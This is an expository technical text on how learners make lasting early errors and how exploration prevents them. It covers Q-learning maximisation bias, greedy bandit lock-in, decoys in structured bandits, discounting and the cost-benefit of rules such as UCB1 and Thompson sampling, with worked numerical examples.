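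A learner with a longer memory can also come to prefer the safe option. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) models a learner that moves its estimate of an option's value a fraction b of the way towards each new reward. The odds that it takes the gamble are exp(λ × the gamble's lead in estimated value), so a larger λ means less exploration. The sure option pays 1, and the gamble's payoffs are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. In the long run, the learner prefers the sure option whenever b(λ + 1) is greater than 2. For example, with b = 0.5 and λ = 4, it takes the gamble in only 34% of rounds, even though the gamble pays 50% more on average.

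Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also ran experiments with 585 people. When the gamble was the better choice, people with higher fitted values of b(λ + 1) took it less often. The effect was limited because many participants learned slowly, with b at or below 0.2. Copying others encouraged people to go back to the gamble, which usually helped them. In simulations based on the fitted model, copying could also lead people to take the gamble more often when it was the worse choice.

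When an option has a rare flaw, most people can become too confident about it and a few too afraid of it, depending on what they have experienced. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people chose as though rare events were rarer than they really were, although less so if the rare event was also extreme. They probably did so because they relied on small samples. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the opposite reaction in people who meet an extremely bad outcome early and then avoid the option as if such outcomes were common.

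### The maximum of noisy estimates

*Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method, has a built-in tendency to overvalue actions. The agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After each step it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − b) × old estimate + b × (reward + γ × highest estimate in the next situation)

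Q-learning can overvalue actions because it updates each estimate using the highest estimated value in the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages +0.5 although neither estimate is biased. Q-learning takes the higher estimate at every update, so the inflated value enters the estimates for earlier situations. Researchers call this overestimation *maximisation bias*.

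The bias grows with the noise and with the number of actions. If the actions are equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56σ with two actions and 1.54σ with ten. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper limit of σ√(2 ln M) on the bias for M actions. When several agents act together, M is the number of possible combinations of their actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations, which raises the limit to 4.8σ.

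*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that overvaluation nearly disappears when one action is clearly better than the others. With two actions and estimation noise of σ = 0.25, the bias is 0.14 if the actions are equally good but less than 0.001 if one is better by 1.

Overestimation can lead to bad decisions when an agent overestimates some actions more than others. Raising every estimate by the same amount leaves its choices unchanged, as Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) note in *ADDQ*. Suppose going left always pays 0.1, while going right leads to ten actions that each pay −0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After four tries of each action, the best-looking one on the right has an observed average of about 0.67, so going right looks much better. If the agent tries all ten equally often, it needs about 60 tries of each before the right side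 looks no better than the left on average. Döring and colleagues prove a lower bound on the overestimation in a problem of this kind. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes four times as much data.

Thrun and Schwartz described the problem in 1993, and in 2010 van Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning* as a remedy. The agent keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. It uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with errors of +1 or −1, the second set's error is independent of the first set's choice, so the estimate averages 0, the true value.

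The remedy can make learners undervalue options. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the first set leads the learner to pick the wrong one 10% of the time, the value from the second set averages 0.9 instead of 1.

In 2016, van Hasselt and others adapted the idea to neural networks as Double DQN, which uses an older copy of the same network as its second estimator. The two copies make similar mistakes, so much of the bias remains. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, tested Double DQN on 57 Atari video games and compared its predictions with the scores it achieved. Double DQN overestimated its scores in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

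Nagarajan and colleagues then trained two estimators that shared most of a network but learned from different batches of experience. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved performance in 47, with an overall score 31% higher than Double DQN's. Using two fully separate networks lowered the estimates further, often too far, and the overall gain was smaller, at 23%. Giving each of those networks its own store of experience reduced overestimation even more but made performance much worse. The agents with the most accurate estimates on average did not play best, so lower bias does not reliably indicate better learning.

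*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), which deals with large numbers of actions, lists remedies that average several estimates, take the lowest of several, or replace the maximum with a softer version. Removing the maximum can slow learning, however. In an experiment in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), updates that used the maximum learned faster than updates that averaged over the agent's actual choices, but they settled above the optimal values when noise was added. Döring and colleagues conclude that neither Q-learning nor double Q-learning works best everywhere. Their method relies more on double Q-learning for actions whose estimated returns vary more than those of the alternatives.

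### Testing an overestimate

An agent tests its estimates by acting on them. In the example with ten actions on the right, the agent goes right and takes the action with the highest estimate. Further results lower that estimate until another action looks better, and the agent tries that one next. Once all ten estimates have fallen below 0.1, the agent goes left. It does not need to try every action 60 times, because it concentrates on the ones it overrates. Overestimation can even be useful if it leads an agent to good actions that it has rarely tried. This may be one reason why Nagarajan and colleagues find that overestimation sometimes helps and sometimes harms.

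Testing does not remove the bias completely. The Atari agents acted on their own estimates throughout training and still finished with estimates that were too high in 56 games.

An agent whose estimates do not influence which data it gets loses the advantage of testing its overestimates first. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, studies Q-learning with fresh samples from a fixed rule that covers every action. Lee's upper bounds on error shrink more slowly for overestimates than for underestimates, because the maximum in the Q-learning update can select positive errors and pass them on. Overestimates need not last longer in every run, but they did in Lee's examples, which is the reverse of the hot stove effect.

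An agent trained on a fixed dataset cannot correct its overestimates, because more training on the same results does not change their averages. Suppose the data contain only four results for each of the ten actions on the right. The highest of the ten averages is above 0.1 in about 99% of such datasets, so an agent trained on them nearly always goes right and loses 0.2 points each time. A double estimator that uses half the results to pick an action and the other half to value it would go right in only 39% of cases. Splitting the results removes the systematic overestimate, but two results per action are too few to show reliably which side is better.

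## When does an early error become permanent?

An early error becomes permanent when none of the results a learner still collects can change its choice. In a simple example, option A pays 1 point with probability 0.6, option B pays 1 point with probability 0.5, and each otherwise pays 0. A greedy learner tries each option once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A pays 0 and B pays 1.

A's average is then 0. B's average will fall from 1 towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it always includes the first payout. Even after 99 failures in a row, it would be 0.01. The learner therefore never returns to A.

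A learner with this start loses an average of 0.1 points per round by choosing B, or about 100 points over 1,000 rounds. One run in five starts this way, so the expected loss from this event alone is about 20 points. Over 2,000 rounds it would be 40 points, so regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

Other starts can also leave the learner on B. If both options pay 0 at first, the learner picks between them at random until one pays, then stays with that one for good. About 45% of the time, that option is B. If both options pay 1 at first, the learner may switch several times before it settles. To see where it settles, consider the lowest value each option's running average would ever reach if the learner kept playing that option. The learner ends up on the option for which this value is higher, which can be B by luck. For example, suppose A's average would never drop below 0.45,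 while B's would at some point dip to 0.40. The learner would leave B for good at or before that dip, because A's average would never fall that low. Over all starts, the greedy learner ends up on B in 34% to 38% of runs.

### More samples before the first choice

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, worked out what happens when learners begin with more than one sample per option. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, buy the one they prefer and leave a review. Each buys only once, so nobody has a reason to try a product just to inform later customers. If everyone buys the product with the higher average rating, the customers together behave like one greedy learner.

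In this model, a *learning failure* means that all but a few customers choose the worse product. In the strictest version, no customer chooses the better one after the initial samples.

Before this work, the standard argument for such failures relied on the better option failing in every one of its initial samples. That quickly becomes very unlikely as the number of samples grows, but much milder bad luck is enough to cause the same failures. The table continues the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and assumes that ties go to A.

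| Initial samples of each option | Chance that A pays only 0s and B pays at least once | Chance that the learner never returns to A | Expected loss over the next 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20 points |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 10% | about 10 points |
| 100 | practically 0 | roughly 0.5% | roughly 0.5 points |

In 11% of runs, A succeeds in four of its ten samples. The learner then stays on B permanently if B's average always stays above 0.4. The chance of that is almost one in two.

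The proof by Banihashem and colleagues has the same two parts. The better option's initial average must fall below some level, and the worse option's average must stay above a slightly higher level forever. These events involve different options, so they are independent, and the probability of failure is at least the product of their probabilities.

If each option is first sampled N₀ times and the gap between the true means is smaller than about 1/√N₀, this product is at least a constant times 1/√N₀. For larger gaps, this lower bound falls exponentially in N₀ times the gap squared. This is why 100 samples help so much more than ten in the example. With 100 samples, a gap of 0.1 is twice the standard deviation of each average.

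The 1/√N₀ bound is conservative. When two options are practically equal, the chance that a greedy learner never returns to a particular one stays near one in four however many initial samples it takes, because extra samples shrink the random swings of both averages by the same factor. The mistake loses the learner very little reward, since the options are so close.

### Slight optimism and slight pessimism

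Customers may also favour or avoid products with few ratings. In the model, a customer can score a product anywhere within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is the product's number of ratings and η sets how far scores can stray. An optimist uses the top of this range and a pessimist uses the bottom.

Suppose all customers are optimists and all n samples of A have given 0. A's score is then √(η/n). B's score settles near 0.5 as its results accumulate, so customers go back to A as long as √(η/n) is above 0.5, or n is below 4η. With η = 0.3, they return to A after one failure but usually not after two. With η = 3, A must fail about a dozen times in a row before they stop returning, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 60,000. Other unlucky sequences can also drive them away, so the full risk is higher.

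A little optimism therefore reduces the risk of a permanent error but does not remove it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the failure probability cannot fall faster than exponentially in η, for any mix of customer optimism and pessimism within the permitted range. They also prove that regret for optimists is at most about T × e^(−Ω(η)) plus a term proportional to η, where T is the number of customers and Ω hides a constant. If η is fixed, the loss grows with T. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, avoids this by letting η grow with the logarithm of T.

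Pessimism does not help. If every customer is pessimistic, to any degree and even to different degrees, the guaranteed failure probability is of the same order as when customers use plain averages. This result requires enough initial samples relative to the most pessimistic customer's degree of pessimism.

A few optimists can protect everyone, because later customers see what the optimists found. If a fraction q of customers are optimistic, the second term of the regret bound is divided by q and the rest of the bound stays the same. With one optimist in twenty, the second term becomes 20 times as large but does not grow with the number of customers.

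Banihashem and colleagues ran simulations with success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, and of 0.51 and 0.49, repeating each setting 1,000 times. The results agreed with the theory. Failure rates were substantial and rose as optimism fell.

### Never trying the better option

An error can become permanent without anyone having a bad experience with the better option. Suppose customers start with no reviews and expect product 1 to succeed 60% of the time and product 2 to succeed 50% of the time. These beliefs are correct in the sense that the true success rates come from the probability distribution the customers have in mind. Customers update by Bayes' rule and buy the product with the higher expected success rate. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.1, nobody ever tries product 2.

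The proof follows product 1's lead in expected success rate, which starts at 0.1. Bayesian beliefs do not drift on average, so the lead still averages 0.1 across runs if it is measured when somebody first tries product 2, or at the end if nobody does. In every run where somebody tries product 2, the lead at that moment is zero or negative, so the runs where nobody tries it must bring the average up to 0.1. The lead can never be more than 1, so those runs must make up at least a tenth of the total.

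This failure comes from the starting beliefs and how product 1 performs, so it resembles the failure of a starting policy that hardly ever tries an option. It harms customers only if product 2 is actually better. Banihashem and colleagues show that expected regret grows linearly if the prior's probability density stays above some positive minimum for every combination of success rates. This guarantee can be weak when beliefs about the two products are strongly linked, because results for product 1 then also change what customers expect from product 2.

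### When one option informs about another

A greedy learner can correct an early error about one option by playing another, if it knows how their success rates are related. Suppose it knows that the success rates of A and B add up to 1.1. If it plays only B, its average success rate approaches 0.5, which implies that A's rate is 0.6. The learner then switches to A, even though it has no new data from A.

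Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when such knowledge is enough. Their learner has a finite list of candidate *reward functions*, including the true one. Each candidate gives an average reward for every option. In each round, the learner finds the candidate with the smallest total squared error on all results so far, then plays that candidate's best option.

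The answer depends on two definitions:

- A problem is *self-identifiable* if knowing the true average of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. No candidate that agrees with the truth about that option can rank it best.
- A *decoy* is a candidate whose best option is inferior in reality, but whose prediction for that option is exactly right.

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. The example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 shows the difference.

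| Candidate | A | B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Decoy | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Correctable alternative | 0.4 | 0.7 | B |

Suppose the list contains only the true function and the decoy. Both predict the same average result for B, so only results from A can distinguish them. The decoy fits better whenever A's observed average is below 0.5. If A's first result is 0, which happens in 40% of runs, the learner adopts the decoy and plays B. B's results average 0.5, as the decoy predicts, so the learner never returns to A.

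A learner whose first try of A succeeds can still abandon A, because it switches to B as soon as A's failures outnumber its successes. The probability that this ever happens, including at the first try, is 0.4/0.6, so the learner ends up on B in two-thirds of runs. A greedy learner that knows nothing about the options does so in only 34% to 38% of runs. Knowing B's exact rate makes the error more likely, because failures on B can no longer send the learner back to A.

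If the correctable alternative replaces the decoy, a learner that gets a 0 from A and a 1 from B adopts the alternative and plays B, expecting a success rate of 0.7. The actual rate is 0.5, so after about a dozen rounds on average, the true function fits the results better and the learner returns to A. It may switch again, but every result from either option helps to distinguish the two candidates, so the error cannot last.

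### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem in the paper by Slivkins and colleagues has two parts. If the problem is self-identifiable, a greedy learner with any initial data has

expected regret after t rounds ≤ T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t)

where T₀ is the number of initial samples, K is the number of options and O hides a constant. The *function gap* Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between an option's true average and the average that another candidate gives it. Regret grows only with the logarithm of time, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

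If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one sample of each option, then with some positive probability it plays the decoy's best option in every later round. This probability is at least

e^(−O(K/Γ²))

with Γ now measured from the decoy instead of the true function. Expected regret is then linear.

For the first part, Slivkins and colleagues suppose that the learner has played an inferior option many times. The option's observed average is then very likely to be within Γ/2 of its true value, and so closer to that value than to any other on the list. A candidate that is wrong about this option therefore fits its results badly. Because the learner chooses a candidate by its fit to all options together, the proof also has to show that the true function's overall error stays small. Once the inferior option has enough samples, the best-fitting candidate must be right about it. Self-identifiability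 then implies that this candidate ranks some other option higher, so the learner stops playing the inferior one.

The second part combines two chance events that favour the decoy. In the first, the single sample from every other option falls close to the decoy's prediction. In the second, the average of the samples from the decoy's best option always stays close to that option's true value. If both happen, the decoy is always the best-fitting candidate. The events are independent because they concern different options, and each has a positive probability.

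The theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure can be tiny. In the two-function example, K is 2 and Γ is 0.2, so K/Γ² is 50. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, but if it were 1, the bound would be about 2 in 10²². Yet with the theorem's normally distributed rewards, which have a standard deviation of 1, the learner would adopt the decoy straight after the first samples in 46% of runs. The theorem shows that a permanent error is possible, but it gives almost no information about how common such errors are. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge this and list better constants as a direction for further work.

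Greedy learning succeeds in self-identifiable problems because these problems are easy. Slivkins and colleagues show that, in such a problem, any algorithm has sublinear regret if it stops playing an option once the data have determined that option's average reward and shown the option to be inferior.

### Where greedy learning fails and where it works

Slivkins and colleagues checked several standard problems for decoys. To fit the theorem, they rounded rewards and parameters to a finite grid.

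In a *linear bandit*, each option is a list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. For example, a machine might have two switches, each of which adds its effect to the output when up and subtracts it when down. The true effects are 0.5 and 0.3, so the best setting is both up, which gives 0.8 on average. If the learner has come to believe that the effects are 0.1 and −0.1, it sets the first switch up and the second down, expecting 0.2. The true average output at this setting is 0.5 − 0.3, which is also 0.2. The learner could discover its error by moving either switch, but it believes that doing so would lower the output.

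Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear bandits with two or more features have a decoy of this kind. The same is true of *Lipschitz bandits*, in which the learner knows only that similar options have similar rewards. A baker may know, for example, that a small change in oven temperature changes the quality of the bread only slightly. A baker who settles on 200°C may believe that quality drops at higher and lower temperatures as fast as this rule allows. Results at 200°C can never contradict that belief, even if the bread would be better at 220°C. Almost all problems in which reward is a polynomial function of the option, such as a parabola, also have decoys.

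Greedy learning does better in some *contextual bandits*, where the learner sees information about the current situation before each choice. Suppose a news site has several slots of candidate articles and shows each visitor one of them. The chance of a click is a weighted sum of the article's features, and the articles in every slot vary in all features. Even if the site always shows the article it expects to do best, it will show a varied mix over time, so it can learn every weight from the clicks. Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoy exists under these conditions if the articles also vary independently across slots.

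Very small variations are enough for this result, but less variation makes learning slower. Earlier work gives a regret bound of about √T/σ after T rounds when random noise with standard deviation σ shifts the features.

The result can fail if some aspect of the situations does not vary. Suppose one slot always holds the same sports article and no other slot contains sport. If the site wrongly concludes that readers dislike sport, it stops showing that article, and the other articles cannot correct the mistake, however varied they are.

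| Problem | Does a greedy learner risk a permanent error? |
|---|---|
| Independent options | Yes |
| Linear bandit with at least two features | Yes, in almost all cases |
| Lipschitz bandit | Yes, in almost all cases |
| Linear contextual bandit, varied situations | No |
| Linear contextual bandit, a feature found in only one option | Yes, in some cases |
| Lipschitz contextual bandit | Yes, in almost all cases |

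Varied situations do not correct the Lipschitz contextual learner's early errors, because each result is informative only about similar situations and options. In the linear case, by contrast, a click on one article changes the predictions for all articles that share its features.

The theorem also extends to episodic reinforcement learning, for a learner that adopts whichever model makes its data most likely and follows the best policy for that model. The learner must choose from a finite list of models that includes the true one. Few practical agents have such a list, so the result shows how an agent can become trapped, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular neural network will.

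A learner can get stuck on a wrong choice even while its estimates keep changing. Slivkins and colleagues show that when there are infinitely many candidate functions, the best-fitting one may change forever while the choice stays the same. An observer who saw the estimates still changing could wrongly conclude that the learner was still correcting its mistake.

### Why an optimal learner can stop too soon

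Economists found that even a learner that weighs the value of information perfectly can make the same permanent error as a greedy learner, which ignores that value.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Each price is an option, and each sale or refusal is a result. The seller has a prior over the possible levels of demand and maximises *discounted* profit, in which a euro counts for less the later it arrives. With a finite set of prices, the seller may never learn which is best and can settle permanently on the wrong one. Two identical sellers can end up charging different prices because their first customers behaved differently.

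Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to a general class of bandit problems. The best policy in these problems is to always play the option with the highest Gittins index, a score that accounts for both the option's expected reward and what the learner could still discover about it. Even under this policy, discounting leads to *incomplete learning*, a positive probability that the learner settles on an inferior option and never identifies the best one.

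Suppose a learner chooses between two machines each round. Machine A always gives 0.5 points. Machine B gives 1 point with probability 0.75 if it is good and 0.25 if it is poor, and the learner starts out thinking these are equally likely. Each round counts for γ times as much as the one before. Every success on B multiplies the odds that B is good by three, and every failure divides them by three, so the learner's belief depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

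The optimal policy is to play B until failures exceed successes by some number m, then switch to A permanently. Playing A reveals nothing about B, so the learner gets no new evidence that would justify switching back. If B is good, the chance that the learner still switches to A is (1/3)ᵐ.

| Discount factor γ | Lead in failures at which the learner quits | Chance of abandoning a good B for ever |
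|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the current round counts) | 1 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 6 | 0.14% |

The first row assumes that the learner tries B when the two machines look equally good. More patient learners make fewer permanent errors, but some risk remains for any γ below 1.

As with greedy learning, links between options can remove the problem. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis studied options whose average rewards all depend linearly on one unknown number. They found that both the greedy and the optimal discounted policies eventually settle on the best option. Results from any option that depends on the unknown number are enough to determine it. Decoys can still occur in linear bandits with two or more unknown weights because a single option reveals only one combination of them, as with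 the two switches.

### Is this an error or a price worth paying?

For the learner in the example, quitting is the right decision. With γ = 0.9, it quits when the chance that B is good has fallen to 10%. If it continued until failures gained a further lead, it would gain 0.18 points on average from the possibility that B is good and lose 0.38 from the possibility that B is poor. Across many learners, nine in ten of those who quit are right about B. The other one in ten also followed the best policy and held reasonable beliefs, but they play the worse machine for ever.

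Whether this counts as an error therefore depends on how the loss is measured. The risk is worth taking under the learner's own objective, discounted reward, but the loss grows without limit when measured by regret, which gives every round equal weight.

Agents that discount future rewards can still learn the whole truth. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied a broad class of problems with discounting and proved that beliefs eventually settle under general conditions, but not always on the truth. They also proved that learning everything is optimal in some of these problems and not in others.

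In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) showed that an agent can always learn every unknown quantity the data can reveal while earning a reward as close as desired to the best possible. An agent that follows a different policy may earn almost as much but never learn these quantities.

The two-machine example suggests why this loses so little reward. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 follows the optimal policy for 100 rounds, then starts testing B again occasionally and never stops. Each test loses at most 0.25 points in that round. Rewards after round 100 are discounted so heavily that all these tests together lose less than 0.0001 discounted points. The learner would eventually find out whether B is good, and could then play the better machine in almost every round.

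The optimal discounted learner thus makes a permanent error to save almost nothing by its own standard. The same error can cause large losses for people who care about later rounds. If the learner is a company choosing a drug or a supplier, people affected decades later may give their own losses full weight. The customers who read reviews are the extreme case. Each buys once and gains nothing from what later customers learn, so their discount factor is effectively 0, which gives the highest risk in the table.

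## Which exploration rules prevent permanent errors, and at what cost?

An exploration rule prevents permanent errors if it keeps returning to every option, however badly that option started. This means it also keeps using rounds on options that really are worse. We can test a rule on the unlucky start from the greedy example. Option A gives 1 point with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.5, but A's first try gives 0 and B's gives 1, so a greedy learner plays B forever.

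In the table, t is the current round, n is the number of times the learner has played an option, and T is the total number of rounds.

| Rule | What it plays | When it tries A again | Long-run regret in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Highest average | Never | Linear: 0.1 points a round in the 34% to 38% of runs that end on B |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Highest average in 90% of rounds, a random option in 10% | 5% chance in each round | Linear: 0.005 points a round |
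| Optimistic start | Highest (successes + 2)/(n + 2) | After about eight more plays of B, on average | Linear: 0.1 points a round in about 16% of runs |
| UCB1 | Highest average + √(2 ln t / n) | Round 5, 6 or 7 | Logarithmic: about 20 ln T |
| Thompson sampling | Highest random draw from current beliefs | 17% chance in round 3, tending to 25% | Logarithmic: about 4.9 ln T |

### Random exploration

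With K options, ε-greedy tries each one with a probability of at least ε/K in every round. In the example, this minimum is 0.05 for A, so the learner waits 20 rounds on average before it tries A again. One more try is rarely enough. B's average soon settles near 0.5, so A needs more successes than failures to beat it. A starts one failure behind, and its successes minus failures rise by 0.2 per try on average, so it needs about ten tries to get ahead. These take about 200 rounds, during which the learner loses about 19 points.

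After that, the learner mostly plays A but still plays B in 5% of rounds. This loses it 5 points per 1,000 rounds forever, so its regret still grows linearly, but 20 times more slowly than for a learner stuck on B.

Reducing ε over time can remove this loss. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a schedule, ε = K/(d²t), for which regret grows only with the logarithm of time. It works if d is smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best, but performance worsens quickly if d is not close to that gap. With d just below 0.1, the learner in the example would choose at random for about the first 200 rounds. But a learner seldom knows the gap in advance. If it doesn't, it can set ε to about T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), as *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) notes. Regret is then no lower on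 easier problems.

If ε falls too fast, early errors last almost as long as they do for a greedy learner. With ε = 1/t, the learner makes only about three random tries of A in the first 1,000 rounds. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) uses only fixed values of ε, because an earlier comparison found no practical advantage in reducing ε over time.

### Optimistic starting values

A learner can also begin by assuming that every option is good and let the results correct it, for example by crediting each option with two imaginary successes. After the unlucky start, A's score is (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 0.67 and B's is (1 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 1. As the learner keeps choosing B, B's score drifts towards 0.5. It is certain to fall below 0.67 at some point, and does so immediately if B's next two tries fail, so the learner returns to A.

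The imaginary results must be good. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, A's score would be 0.33 and B's would still drift towards 0.5, so the learner would return to A in fewer than a quarter of runs.

This optimism fades with repeated failures. If A fails three times in a row, its score drops to 2/5 = 0.4, and B's score may never fall that low. Across all possible early outcomes, the learner still ends up on B in about 16% of runs.

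### Upper confidence bounds

UCB1 avoids this problem because its exploration bonus grows while an option is idle. It scores each option with an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a value that the option's true average is unlikely to exceed. The bonus, √(2 ln t / n), shrinks as the option's play count n increases and rises slowly with the round number t.

In round 3, A's score is 0 + 1.48 and B's is 1 + 1.48, so the learner plays B. By round 5, A's score has risen to 1.79. B has had three tries, so its bonus is 1.04, and its score is below A's unless all three succeeded. The learner therefore returns to A in round 5 with probability 75%. Even if B never fails, its score in round 7 is 1.88 against 1.97 for A, so the learner returns to A by then.

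No run of bad luck can permanently exclude A, because ln t grows without limit. However, the bonus must be large enough to keep regret logarithmic. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* considers bonuses of the form √(ρ ln t / n), where ρ = 0 gives the greedy rule and UCB1 sets ρ = 2. For rewards between 0 and 1, regret is logarithmic on every problem if ρ is above 0.5. For a smaller ρ, regret on some problems grows almost as fast as T^(1−2ρ).

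UCB1's exploration loses many points at first. Over time the rule keeps the two options' scores roughly equal, so we can estimate how often it plays each. After 1,000 rounds it has played B about 250 times and lost about 25 points, only slightly better than a greedy learner's average loss of about 34 to 38. After 10,000 rounds UCB1 has lost about 88 points and the greedy learner about 350.

### Thompson sampling

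In Thompson sampling, the learner plays each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. William Thompson proposed the rule in 1933, in the first paper on bandit problems, but the first proof that its regret grows logarithmically came in 2012. In the version for rewards of 0 or 1 in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), the learner starts with the belief that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its belief about an option is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. The learner draws a value from each option's distribution in each round.

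After the unlucky start, A's distribution is Beta(1, 2), with mean 0.33, and B's is Beta(2, 1), with mean 0.67. A's draw is higher than B's with probability 1/6. If the learner keeps playing B, its belief about B narrows around 0.5, and this probability rises towards 1/4, the chance that a draw from Beta(1, 2) exceeds 0.5. It does not fall towards zero, because only new results from A can narrow the belief about A.

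*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares Thompson sampling with a greedy learner on three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 rounds each, Thompson sampling was playing the best option by the end in the vast majority of runs. Its average loss per round fell towards zero, while the greedy learner's did not.

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that, in the long run, a rule with low regret on every problem must play a worse option at least ln T / D times on average, where D measures how quickly the learner can tell from results that the option is worse. In the example D is 0.0204, so the learner must play B about 49 ln T times, losing 4.9 ln T points. Thompson sampling reaches this limit, while UCB1's regret grows about four times as fast.

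### Biased averages and rare large losses

UCB1 and Thompson sampling still leave averages too low, because they also sample an option less after bad results. Nie and colleagues ran four rules for 100 rounds on five options and measured how often at least three of the five averages were below the true values. This happened in 74% of runs with lil' UCB, 67% with Thompson sampling, 66% with the greedy learner and 59% with ε-greedy. It would happen in 50% of runs if the learner fixed its sample sizes in advance.

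The bias can fade very slowly. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* derives its size for UCB1. If two options both succeed half the time, each option's average is about 0.003 too low after 1,000 rounds, or 13% of its standard error (the typical size of its random error). After a million rounds, the bias is still almost 10% of the standard error. This hardly affects the learner's choices, but it can mislead an analyst. In one of the paper's examples, with three equally good options and 1,000 rounds, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 6.8%. More exploration reduces the bias, but halving it relative to the standard error takes four times the regret.

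Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that when options are equally good, the share of rounds Thompson sampling gives each one varies from run to run, however long the learner plays. The averages also do not follow the usual bell curve. Standard confidence intervals can therefore be wrong. Han simulates the correct distribution instead, while *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) adds optimism to the rule to make the sample sizes predictable.

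Rare runs with very large losses are a greater danger. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) proved that under rules that reach the Lai–Robbins limit, the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x for practically all continuous reward distributions. A loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. The most likely cause is the same as in the hot stove effect. The best option does badly in its first few tries, and the learner then plays it rarely for a long time. The error can last for most of a long run, though it is not permanent.

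Fan and Glynn also show that more exploration reduces this risk. If the learner explores 50% more, the probability of a loss larger than x falls about as fast as 1/x^1.5, so a loss ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. The extra exploration also protects learners that underestimate how noisy rewards are. Without it, their exploration bonuses are too small, so they give too much weight to a few bad results. Their expected regret can then grow almost linearly if the best option's rewards are much noisier than they assume.

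### Accepting some lock-in

If a learner has only a limited number of rounds, a small risk of permanent error may cost less than continued exploration. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, make this case with a more general form of the optimistic start. Their *regularised greedy* rule plays the option with the highest score

(successes + α) / (plays + β)

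The learner in the table, with its two imaginary successes, has α = β = 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any fixed α and β, the learner eventually plays a single option forever. Larger values make that option more likely to be the best one.

They split regret into a *lock-in term*, the loss from settling on a worse option, and a *cost of delay*, the loss from taking longer to drop worse options. Both depend on the margin m = α − p₁β, where p₁ is the best option's true success rate. With two options whose rates differ by δ, regret is at most about

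T × δ × ½ exp(−2mδ / (p₁(1 − p₁))) + m

An optimistic start causes a delay because it also inflates the worse option's score. In the example, B's score takes m/0.1 plays on average to fall to A's true rate of 0.6. Each play loses 0.1 points, so the delay loses m points in total.

The lock-in term is the product of the number of rounds, the loss per round, and the probability of ending on B. That probability falls exponentially as the margin grows, because A can only drop out after a run of failures long enough to use up the margin. A larger margin requires a longer run, which multiplies the probability by a factor below 1.

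| α and β | Cost of delay | Lock-in term, 1,000 rounds | Lock-in term, 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 points | 9.4 points | 944 points |
| 11 | 4.4 points | 1.3 points | 128 points |
| 20 | 8 points | 0.06 points | 6.4 points |

For 1,000 rounds, α = β = 11 is close to the best choice, with a total of 5.7 points and about a 1% chance of ending on B. For 100,000 rounds, the best value is about 25, and the total roughly doubles to 11 points. For 24 rounds or fewer, the plain greedy rule is best according to the formula. The formula is an approximation for large α and overestimates the chance of ending on B when α is small. With α = β = 2, it gives 26% instead of about 16%.

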